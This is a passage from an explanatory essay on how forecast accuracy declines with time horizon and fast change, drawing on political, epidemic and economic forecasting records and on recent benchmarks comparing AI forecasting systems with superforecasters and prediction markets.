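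When Clements and Ozgul used the whole record up to the collapse, faster increases generally gave weaker warning signs, because the population collapsed sooner and left less data. When they kept only the last 240 or so measurements from each run, faster increases gave stronger signs, because more had changed within the same number of measurements. Faster change therefore weakens the warning signs mainly by shortening the record. Measuring more often might recover some of the loss, but van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021), in *No warning for slow transitions*, find that the record also has to be long enough to capture how quickly the system responds. The present climate is a difficult case because human activity is changing it quickly compared with how fast some of its parts respond. A new AI ability may not be a tipping point in this sense, in which case there would be no slowing recovery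 to detect.

Some events don't belong to any existing series. Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, distinguish ordinary random variation from unexpected extreme events and from unexpected changes in the probabilities. The Oxford Martin School illustrates the difference with dice. Three sixes in a row should turn up about once in 216 tries, and ten in a row about once in 60 million. But if a hidden magnet favours sixes, both calculations are wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

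The K in the error formula measures only variation that has already appeared in the data, so it accounts for chance but not for a new influence on the outcome. The formula is therefore best read as a minimum error for quantities with a history, and it gives no estimate for an event without one.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

The random-walk model also assumes that publishing a forecast has no effect on the outcome. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this assumption fails for the economy. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), he believed that any authoritative forecast would change what people did and so make the forecast wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster could in principle allow for this reaction and publish a forecast that would come true.

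Suppose a cyberattack has a 60% chance of succeeding if nobody expects it, but defenders prepare more when the published forecast is higher, so a forecast of f lowers the chance to 0.6 − 0.4f. A forecast of 60% would lead defenders to prepare enough to lower the chance to 36%. A forecast stays accurate after publication only if f = 0.6 − 0.4f, which gives about 43%.

This solution can disappear when people react all at once. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, the government orders social distancing and there are few infections. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the government does nothing and there are many, so any published forecast will be wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by giving two forecasts, one with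 social distancing and one without, because the government's choice doesn't change the correct forecast for either case.

Two forecasts are also more useful to the government because it can compare them to see what its choice would achieve. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend such conditional questions for AI policy. They point out that an official who is told that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular policy would change it. However, only one of the two conditions comes about, so nobody can score the other forecast.

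Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which became a target for the industry. They argue that forecasts of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, similarly affect funding, careers and regulation. A forecast of rapid progress could attract investment that speeds up progress. It isn't always obvious whether a forecast will make the predicted outcome more or less likely. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a prediction market's price can strengthen a leading candidate if enough people treat it as common knowledge. The price can also weaken the candidate if supporters stay at home or opponents rally.

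Accuracy is then not enough to decide which forecast to publish. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecaster can always find well-calibrated forecasts of events that the forecasts influence, but that these aren't always desirable. For example, the customers of a financially sound bank might all withdraw their money if they hear that a run is likely. A forecast of a run and a forecast of no run would then both come true and score equally well.

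Speed changes how much a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. A warning can prevent an attack only if defenders have time to respond. If banks need nine months to respond and the warning comes four months ahead, they can't prevent the attack, so the forecast is more likely to prove accurate but does less good. Traders and automatic systems can react within seconds, so a published forecast can still change the outcome at very short horizons. A shorter useful forecasting range therefore affects users differently, and a good accuracy score may partly reflect how little anyone could do in response to the forecast.

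## How quickly does accuracy fall with the time horizon?

In the random-walk model, squared error grows at least in proportion to the horizon. The accuracy of real forecasts changes less regularly. On questions about world politics, superforecasters did about as well a year ahead as four months ahead. Teams forecasting Covid-19 cases in Germany and Poland could beat a simple baseline only at horizons shorter than four weeks. On one website, long-range forecasts have slightly better scores than short-range ones. Much of this variation comes from which questions people choose to ask, and from whether researchers compare different questions or follow the same ones over time.

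### Political forecasts over months and decades

The Good Judgment Project, which first identified superforecasters, measured accuracy by time horizon from the second to the fourth year of its tournament. Its measure, AUC, is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect foresight gives 1.

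About 375 days before a question closed, the project's ordinary forecasters did roughly as well as guessing. Superforecasters did much better, and they were about as accurate 375 days ahead as 125 days ahead, so most of their improvement came in the last four months. Just before closing, both groups were nearly always right. AUC measures only how well forecasters rank events by likelihood, and halving every probability would leave it unchanged, so these results don't show whether the forecasters' probabilities stayed well calibrated.

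Older, longer-range forecasts are hard to score. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed them in 2019 and found that many were too vague to judge, few came with probabilities, and there was usually no baseline to show how hard the question had been (quoted by the blogger niplav in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*). For example, if someone wrote in 1975 that computers would soon transform the office, nobody could say how accurate that was without a date or a test of what counts as "transformed".

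*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, is based on a better record. Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the probabilities of events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and by 2022 all of these forecasts could be scored. Both groups judged how likely each of about twenty countries and groups was to declare that it had nuclear weapons and confirm it with a test. The 1997 forecasters also judged the likelihood of 40 possible changes to national borders.

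| Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base rate here is the share of events that happened within each period. Nobody could have known it in advance, so it is a harder baseline to beat than it looks.

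Forecasts scored worse at longer horizons, and the decline was about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Some of the decline came from events becoming more common over longer periods, since rare events are easier to score well on. Only 2% of the nuclear events happened within 5 years, but 12% happened within 25. Comparing each score with the score from always predicting the base rate allows for this. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was still half that of the base rate at 25 years. On borders, forecasters' errors were about a third smaller than the base rate's at 5 and 10 years but only about a tenth smaller at 25, so border forecasts may not be useful much beyond that.

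The specialists on nuclear weapons had knowledge that stayed relevant for a long time. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Specialists on borders had no such advantage over the other forecasters at any horizon.

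These results come from a small and favourable sample. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that rarely change, and all the nuclear events come from just three countries. The forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The scores also depend on how events happened to turn out. The specialists' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, but disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war. In Tetlock's larger project, which asked about leaders, policies and economic indicators up to five years ahead, specialists struggled to beat base rates.

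Long-range forecasts can also fail because people add up risk badly. If an event has a constant chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

A 10% chance in each five-year period becomes 41% over 25 years. Some people leave their 25-year estimate close to 10%, and others add the five periods and get 50%. If the events start happening twice as often, the chance over 25 years rises to 65%, and a forecaster who still uses the old rate will underestimate it by 24 percentage points.

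### The same question or different questions?

In larger datasets, accuracy falls more slowly as the time horizon grows, or even rises. niplav collected about 48,000 crowd forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 individual ones from PredictionBook, a site where people record their own predictions. The longest reached nearly four years ahead on Metaculus and ten on PredictionBook, but on both sites about three-quarters of the forecasts were made less than a year before resolution. niplav measured how the time horizon affected accuracy in several ways.

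| Change in Brier score for each extra 30 days | PredictionBook | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts together | −0.0003 | +0.0004 |
| Comparing questions with one another | −0.0006 | No clear change |
| Following the same question | +0.07 | +0.09 |

When all forecasts are pooled, an extra month before resolution hardly changes the score, and on PredictionBook longer horizons go with slightly better scores. Within a single question, each extra month worsens the score by 0.07 to 0.09, about a third of the gap between a perfect score and the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. At that rate, scores would approach or pass 1, the worst possible, within about a year, so the rate applies to the weeks and months before a question resolves rather than to years.

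The two kinds of comparison give different results because people ask different questions about the near and distant future. A question about next month might concern a close election, while one about the next decade might concern the size of a population, which demographers can project fairly well. The distant question can be easier, even though forecasts of either would improve as its date approached. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group weakens or reverses in the combined data.

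Following one question over time creates another problem. Many questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline, and the time left for it to happen keeps shrinking. Suppose a government has a steady 5.6% chance of falling each month, and forecasters are asked whether it will fall within the year. With twelve months left, the best forecast is 50%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the government is still standing with three months left, the best forecast is 16% and the expected score is 0.13. With one month left, they are 5.6% and 0.05. The score improves because less time remains, even though the forecaster has learned nothing more about when governments fall.

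A cleaner test would keep the forecast period the same length and change only how far ahead it is. For example, researchers could ask in January, June and November whether the government will fall in December. If the government fell before one of the later forecasts, they would have to treat that case separately, because the forecast would be trivially easy.

It is also hard to tell from these records how far ahead forecasts are useful. niplav fitted two curves to the Metaculus forecasts, each levelling off at 0.25, and looked for the time horizon at which the score reached 0.24. One curve gave 3.6 years and the other 75 days.

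Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, controlled for differences in difficulty between questions by forecasting each result several times, at different horizons. It used eight randomised trials of aid programmes, including cash grants in Sri Lanka, deworming in Kenya and psychotherapy in Pakistan, which had followed people for 5 to 20 years. It then used a statistical method to predict each programme's later effect from the early surveys. For example, predicting a ten-year effect from two years of data gives a horizon of eight years, and predicting the same effect from six years of data gives a horizon of four.

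The outcomes ranged from income to weight, so Rethink Priorities converted the effects into standard deviations. After a correction for average bias, the squared error grew roughly linearly, by about 0.0009 a year. Over 20 years that adds up to 0.018, a third of the variance of the long-run effects. But the 95% confidence interval for the yearly increase ran from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are also consistent with no decline in accuracy. Without the matching by question, the estimate was 0.0026 a year, nearly three times as large. Mixing questions therefore made accuracy appear to fall faster in this data, although it had completely hidden the decline on PredictionBook.

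The random-walk model predicts a straight line for a forecaster who already knows the trend. Eight trials are too few to distinguish that line from a gentle curve, and the two differ greatly at long range. Rethink Priorities calculated how far ahead a forecast should get only a tenth of the weight, with the rest going to what the person believed beforehand. Extending the straight line gave 561 years, while a curve bending upwards gave 68 years and one bending downwards gave about 13,000.

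Trial results are also easier to forecast in one respect, because a drought or recession affects both the people who received the programme and those who didn't. Much of its effect therefore cancels out when researchers compare the two groups. Forecasts of AI progress have no control group, so shocks can add more to the error.

### Language models and markets

Prophet Arena, an ongoing test of language models, compares their forecasts with prices on the exchange Kalshi at several moments before each event resolves. Each new forecast comes halfway between the previous one and the closing time. If an event enters the test 16 days before closing, the models forecast it with 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days left, and then at shorter intervals. Every model receives the same news and market prices.

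*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, 76% of them in sport. Both the models and the market generally became more accurate as resolution approached. Long before resolution, several of the leading models had better Brier scores than the market. The market overtook them close to resolution because traders responded to news faster and, in live sport, could trade while watching the match. Excluding the last three hours before resolution, the best model, GPT-5, scored 0.184 overall and the market scored 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error.

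The long-range and short-range scores don't cover the same events, because an event that enters the test two days before it closes has no 16-day score. Raw scores also reflect difficulty as well as skill, since the same event can be very uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before it resolves. Yang and colleagues therefore use the market at each moment as a baseline. But the models had already seen the market's price, so beating it far ahead shows that they could improve on the price, not that they would have beaten it without seeing it.

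We can also learn little from sport about events that speed up, because a football match lasts as long as it used to and its date is usually fixed months in advance. Measuring how accuracy changes during rapid growth requires a record of something that grew rapidly.

### Forecasting an epidemic

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths from many research teams and combined them into an "ensemble", for much of the pandemic by taking the median. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) found that errors in forecasts of deaths were three to five times as large 20 weeks ahead as one week ahead. An earlier Hub analysis, quoted in *Spatiotemporal prediction of COVID-19 cases using inter- and intra-county proxies*, found that all 23 models it covered became less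 accurate and more variable between one week ahead and four.

A random walk with a known trend would give a similar result. Its typical error grows with the square root of time, so it would be about 4.5 times as large at 20 weeks as at one week. On average, then, forecast accuracy during the pandemic fell at a fairly ordinary rate as the horizon lengthened.

That average combines quiet months with periods when the epidemic was growing fast. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examines 9.7 million forecasts of cases one to four weeks ahead, which were least accurate when case numbers were changing rapidly. During phases of growth, the 95% intervals, which should contain the outcome 95% of the time, contained it less than 50% of the time.

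Influenza forecasts show that a longer time horizon can, by itself, have a much smaller effect on accuracy. FluSight, an American forecasting programme, combines many teams' forecasts of hospital admissions. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes one week ahead and 84% four weeks ahead in the first season, and 86% and 78% in the second. Coverage therefore fell by six to eight percentage points over three extra weeks. Influenza forecasts also got worse when admissions changed rapidly. As admissions rose and peaked in the winter of 2022–23, only one model's 95% intervals contained more than 80% of outcomes, and that model relied on human judgment. The two diseases differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but accuracy fell several times as much during the growth of Covid-19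 as it did when influenza forecasts looked three weeks further ahead.

During one COVID-19 wave, forecasters could predict deaths further ahead than cases. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* followed 13 teams from October to December 2020, at the start of both countries' second wave. Several models beat a simple baseline for deaths up to four weeks ahead, but for cases only at shorter horizons. This is probably because most people who will die in the next few weeks have already caught the disease, and many already appear in the case counts. Next month's cases depend on infections that haven't happened yet and on how people and governments respond.

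### When growth starts or stops

Many of the largest errors came at turning points. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that US forecasts of Covid-19 deaths were consistently too low when deaths were rising and too high when they were falling. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that the combined forecasts underestimated the beginnings and ends of waves and greatly overestimated their peaks. The real peaks still fell within the forecast intervals, so a hospital that planned for the whole range would have been prepared.

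Slow data explain part of the problem. A French model of intensive-care use made large errors at the peaks and troughs of waves. It relied on changes in intensive-care admissions, which can lag changes in infections by about two weeks, according to *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19-related hospital strain in France*, so it was extending a trend that might already have ended.

Professional economic forecasters also made repeated errors when inflation rose after the first year of the pandemic. In December 2020, Federal Reserve officials' median projection for US inflation in 2021 was 1.8% on their preferred measure. A year later, after months of rapid price rises, their median projection for 2022 was 2.6%. Inflation ended both years above 5%. The second miss shows that forecasters can err in the same direction again after a change has become visible. Hendry's British growth forecasts failed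 in the same way, by repeatedly predicting a return to the old average. The two Federal Reserve projections had the same horizon, so they don't show how accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens.

Time-series models forecast a series of numbers from its past values alone. Google trained one of these, TimesFM-3, on more than a trillion data points and released it in August 2026. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) tested it on 7,200 artificial series of nine kinds, which it couldn't have seen in training. It was dependable up to 12 steps ahead, with an error never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given kind and length of series. Every classical statistical method had an error at least 2.2 times the best in at least one case.

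Ebrahim and El-Kotory then extended the horizon to 48 steps. One kind of series followed an S-shaped growth curve, and its longest version had already levelled off near 200 when the forecast began. The series stayed there, but TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the last step. The forecasts from two similar models also fell, to 98 for TimesFM-2.5 and 146 for Chronos-2, and the cause is unknown. TimesFM-3's average error was about seven and a half times the error from repeating the last value.

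Even without that series, the methods ranked differently at longer horizons. Up to 24 steps ahead, TimesFM-3 had a better worst case than automatic ARIMA, a standard statistical method. From 25 to 48 steps, its worst error was 1.80 times the best method's, compared with 1.41 times for ARIMA. Both methods' forecasts also became more overconfident. TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained 79% of outcomes in the first 12 steps and 76% in the last 24, while ARIMA's coverage fell from 76% to 72%.

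The results on real data were less dramatic. Ebrahim and El-Kotory forecast 101 monthly US economic series for January 2025 to June 2026 using earlier data. TimesFM-3 and the classical methods were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference. In a few series, TimesFM-3 extended a recent movement, such as the interest-rate cuts of 2024, much too far, which worsened its average.

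Models of this kind may be most useful when the record is short, as it is after a trend break. On 1,000 real monthly series, with only the last 24 months available, TimesFM-3's average error was about 5% lower than the best classical method's. With the full history, a combination of classical methods did as well as TimesFM-3. Ebrahim and El-Kotory didn't test whether the difference at 24 months could be due to chance.

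AI benchmark scores also level off, because no model can score more than 100%. A method that uses only the numbers has no information about this ceiling, but a person or a language model can read what the benchmark measures. The failure on the levelled-off series is therefore more reason to distrust automatic trend-fitting than to distrust AI forecasters that research a question before answering it.

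### Does fast change make accuracy fall more steeply?

Fast change could make all forecasts worse by a similar amount, or it could affect distant ones most. The pandemic evidence clearly shows that forecasts were worse during rapid growth. It is weaker evidence of how much further accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, because the finding that fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the intervals covers forecasts from one to four weeks ahead.

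Compounding is a good reason to expect accuracy to fall more steeply. The error from a wrong growth rate builds up over time, and does so faster when growth is fast. If cases grow by 50% a week and a forecaster assumes 20%, the actual number will be 25% above the forecast after one week and 144% above it after four.

Accuracy falls steeply partly because the horizon is measured in calendar time. If cases in an epidemic double every week, a four-week forecast spans four doublings. The length of the tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, has recently doubled about every three and a half months, so four doublings take about 14 months. By this rough conversion, forecasting AI abilities 14 months ahead is like forecasting a fast-growing epidemic four weeks ahead. Covid-19 forecasters found that very hard, even with many research teams working on it every week.

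Forecasters of AI have much less data than the Covid-19 forecasting teams did. New case counts arrived constantly from every state, and each wave gave the teams another chance to learn from their mistakes. Leading AI companies release only a few major models a year, and there is only one history of AI progress to learn from. But Covid-19 waves turned within weeks or months as people became immune and changed their behaviour. If a trend in AI lasts for several years, forecasters have more time to measure it and fewer turning points to predict.

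The contrast between deaths and cases may apply to AI forecasting better than any particular number does. Deaths were easier to forecast because their causes were already visible. Similarly, some of the models that companies will release in the next few months already exist. People who can test them are well placed to forecast what the public will soon be able to do, while outsiders have to work from the models already released. Beyond the next generation of models, even insiders have to forecast research that nobody has done yet.

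The political record is a better guide to events that AI barely affects. Borders and nuclear arsenals changed slowly enough for forecasters to beat the base rate for decades, and whether a country will join a treaty on AI might be similarly predictable. Which tasks the treaty should cover depends on what AI can do by the time the treaty takes effect, so the epidemic forecasts are a closer comparison for that question.

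## How do AI forecasters work, how accurate are they and how fast do they improve?

Most political and epidemic forecasts with long track records came from people or statistical models. Because an AI forecaster can read, it can research a question and weigh the evidence much as a person does. In 2024 the best AI forecasters were clearly less accurate than the best people. By late 2026 they were about equally accurate, at least on questions that resolve within a few months.

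### From a question to a probability

Cassi, a forecasting company, has built one of the most accurate AI forecasters. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) outlines how it works. The system starts by splitting the question into smaller ones. For example, Metaculus asked bots in early 2026 whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March. A system might look up whether OpenAI had hired banks, and how long other companies took to file after hiring theirs, because a search for the exact question is unlikely to settle it.

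Cassi's system then writes search queries, retrieves web pages and discards those that are irrelevant or out of date. A language model's training data end at a fixed date, so all its facts about later events come from this step. An old article about OpenAI's plans could make the forecast worse than having no article.

Several language models then make their own forecasts. In the version Bastani and colleagues describe, these were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Another model reads their reasoning and gives a final probability. If the question comes from a prediction market, the system also compares its forecast with the market price. When the two are far apart, a model reviews the forecast and can change it. This last step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

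The AI company xAI took a much simpler approach. It gave its model Grok the question and tools for searching the web, searching posts on X and running code, then averaged eight forecasts. In early 2026 the two systems were tied for second on ForecastBench, behind the superforecasters.

Averaging helps because some of the errors cancel. Suppose each forecast has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of k forecasts then has an error variance of

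σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If the correlation between forecasts' errors (ρ) is 0.8, as it might be when one model answers the same question eight times, averaging the eight answers removes about 18% of the squared error. If ρ is 0.4, it removes just over half. Averaging more forecasts doesn't remove the errors they all share, so builders look for models that make different mistakes. The best open-source bot in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament included Grok because its forecasts were less correlated with those of the other models.

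The formula assumes that the forecasts are equally good. When Metaculus combined the tournament's best bots, teams of two to ten did somewhat better than the top bot alone. Larger teams did worse, because each added bot was weaker than the last.

A developer can make one more correction if a system is regularly too confident or too cautious. Logistic recalibration, also known as Platt scaling, replaces a probability p with

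p′ = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bL)), where L = ln(p/(1 − p)).

L is the logarithm of the odds. The developer chooses the a and b that would have given the best scores on earlier questions. A b above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, which helps when they are too cautious, and a negative a lowers every forecast, which helps when they are too high overall. With a = 0 and b = 1.5, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (odds of 8 to 1).

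When Metaculus recalibrated bot forecasts from two earlier seasons, their Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016. Cassi skips this step on the grounds that current models are already broadly well calibrated, and the bot makers Metaculus surveyed disagree about whether it helps. Recalibration relies on a system continuing to make the same kind of error. If events speed up and the system starts to underestimate change, recalibration parameters (a and b) fitted to calmer years won't correct it.

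### What makes one AI forecaster better than another?

Metaculus tests language models by running 65 bots of its own with the same short prompt. Most differ only in the model, though some use different search services. In spring 2026 it ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight did better at the higher one. If the setting made no difference and the results were independent, that would happen about once in 256 tries. The results aren't fully independent, because all the bots answered the same questions. The search service made no clear difference.

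The software around the model has become more important. Metaculus's best simple bot dropped from second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 to 14th of 134 that fall and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Astral Codex Ten cites a Metaculus estimate that good software improves forecasts as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. More recently, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems. Building a good specialised system doesn't take a large company, since hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in spring 2026.

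A bot can inherit human forecasting habits from its prompt. In its prompt, Metaculus asks the model to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each answer could come about. It also tells the model to give extra weight to the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This advice is sensible for most tournament questions, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions that spring resolved "no". But on a question about AI research, where progress at one company has recently doubled in speed, it could make a bot expect too little change.

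### ForecastBench and the July 2026 result

ForecastBench releases 500 new questions every two weeks, all about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't have leaked into a model's training data. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of riots. One was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. The other half are market questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date.

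New models answer different questions from those that the superforecasters answered in 2024, so raw scores could differ just because one set was harder. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the market's own error:

(f − o)² − (m − o)²

As before, f is the forecast and o is the outcome, and m is the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose the market gives an event a 60% chance, a forecaster gives it 70%, and it happens. The adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07, and a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. If the market had given the event 95% and the forecaster 97%, the adjusted score would be only −0.0016, because the market price left little room for improvement. ForecastBench then adds the average difficulty back, so the result looks like an ordinary Brier score.

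Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's skill, the question's difficulty and chance, and estimates skill and difficulty from all the scores together. This works as long as a chain of overlapping question sets connects the forecasters.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) used these adjusted scores to measure progress up to October 2025. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 0.131. GPT-4.5, released almost two years later, scored 0.101, and the superforecasters scored 0.081. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so GPT-4.5 achieved 60% of the possible improvement on that baseline and the superforecasters achieved 68%.

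The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending that trend projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. A few months later, the gap was 0.017, or about one year of progress at that rate.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. For each system, it calculated how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. These p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05 before they call a gap real, and all four were well above that.

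The lack of a detectable gap on market questions doesn't prove that AI has caught up with the superforecasters. Only 57 of the market questions in the superforecasters' record have resolved, so the test could miss a modest difference. AI also reached this point in July, ahead of the November projection, partly because "no detectable gap" is an easier standard than catching up completely. The evidence for AI is stronger on dataset questions, where it matched the superforecasters in May 2026, a month before the trend line predicted. 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard by July. Dataset questions involve looking up data and calculating base rates, which suits language models well.

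### Is the comparison with superforecasters fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the July result. Its *Not So Fast* objects first that the human scores come from a single session in July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that the comparison gets less reliable with time. Many human forecasters now use AI for research, so today's superforecasters might beat their own 2024 scores. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

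The old baseline also makes the published figures easy to misread. Since March 2026 ForecastBench has reported a Brier Index,

100 × (1 − √score),

so that, as Epoch AI explains, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August they trailed Cassi's by 75.6 to 76.6. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts in between. Their index fell because newer questions were harder, which changes the amount that ForecastBench adds back to everyone's score.

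The market's index is a better reference, because it falls along with the others. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that it was 76.3 in April and 72.3 in August. The best AI system therefore went from about half a point below the market to more than four points above it, while the superforecasters stayed three to four points above. AI's overtaking of the superforecasters reflects a real improvement, even though the scoring caused most of the fall in the superforecasters' index.

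Good Judgment also points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project's experiments, teams consistently beat individuals. But the human baseline is the median of 39 forecasts, which cancels many individual errors, just as Cassi's system gains from combining several models. Teammates can also share useful documents and point out misread questions, so real teams would probably have done somewhat better. Updating is a separate skill, and leaving it out doesn't bias a test of how well people and AI systems forecast from the same date.

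Some market questions are also unlike the questions decision-makers ask. Good Judgment gives the example of whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. Officials more often want to know what will happen if they adopt a policy. Alexander reports that AI systems were significantly worse at such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025. A year later, experts at the institute still thought AI was worse than the top superforecasters at these questions. AI forecasters may therefore be less useful to governments than their parity on ordinary questions suggests.

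### Are AI forecasters copying the market?

ForecastBench gives its forecasters a recent market price for each market question, so it is unclear how much the AI systems add to that price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. When models had no prices or other tools, they improved by 0.036 a year on market questions, compared with 0.015 when they could see the prices. They started from a much lower level without them, so they had more room to improve.

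Dominus used 423,396 forecasts to measure how much each forecaster improved on the market. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. That test is slightly harsh, because the price in the prompt was ten days older and therefore less accurate. A fairer benchmark is the Brier Index of 70.9 that a forecaster would get by repeating the older price. Three-quarters of the entries on the main leaderboard scored no higher.

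ForecastBench also runs the same basic models with and without the price in the prompt. Their typical index was 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored even higher by copying the price exactly. The gap shows how much of a good score can come from the prompt, but it is weak evidence about systems that do their own research, because these models had no access to news.

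Copying can't explain Cassi's result, because a forecaster that repeats the due-date price gets an adjusted score of exactly zero. Cassi's latest system scored −0.022 (95% interval −0.040 to −0.006). The superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored −0.017 (−0.035 to −0.002). Neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the 527 entries tested. But the dispute already centred on these two before Dominus ran the test, so it is reasonable to judge them separately. Both probably add information to the market price, but the data can't show which adds more.

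General language models probably add less. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, analyses 25 rounds of ForecastBench and concludes that the models' contribution has stayed close to zero as they have grown. Superforecasters contributed at least ten times as much in the one round with human data. The preprint came out about two weeks before Cassi's new system first passed the superforecasters on market questions.

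The Financial Times tested an AI system on past Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, and Good Judgment reports that the system matched the market's forecasts but did not beat them. For one decision, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while the market gave it a little over 90%. The superforecasters were right, but they gained little by being certain. Moving from 92% to 100% improves a Brier score by only 0.0064 if the event happens, and if the cut hadn't happened, their score would have been 1, the worst possible.

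Relying on the market is a sensible way to forecast an event that people are already betting on, but it doesn't help a regulator who asks about a kind of cyberattack that no market covers. The dataset questions are better evidence of how well AI can forecast in that case, because they have no crowd forecast to copy. Tests in which AI systems and people independently research the same new questions are also better evidence.

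### A live contest with professional forecasters

Metaculus runs such a test, FutureEval, in which bots and its pro forecasters answer the same questions in the same season. Ten Pros took part in spring 2026 and had three days for each question. They could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots. FutureEval addresses two of Good Judgment's objections to ForecastBench, because its human scores are current and its human forecasters can work together.

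Metaculus ranked the bots on questions that the Pros didn't answer and put the top ten on the bot team, so that no bot could get in through luck on the questions that decide the contest. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

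A score of zero means the bots and the Pros tied. If the bots give an event a 50% chance, the Pros give it 60%, and it happens, the bots score −18. If it doesn't happen, the bots score +22, because they gave that outcome a 50% chance and the Pros gave it 40%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
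| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

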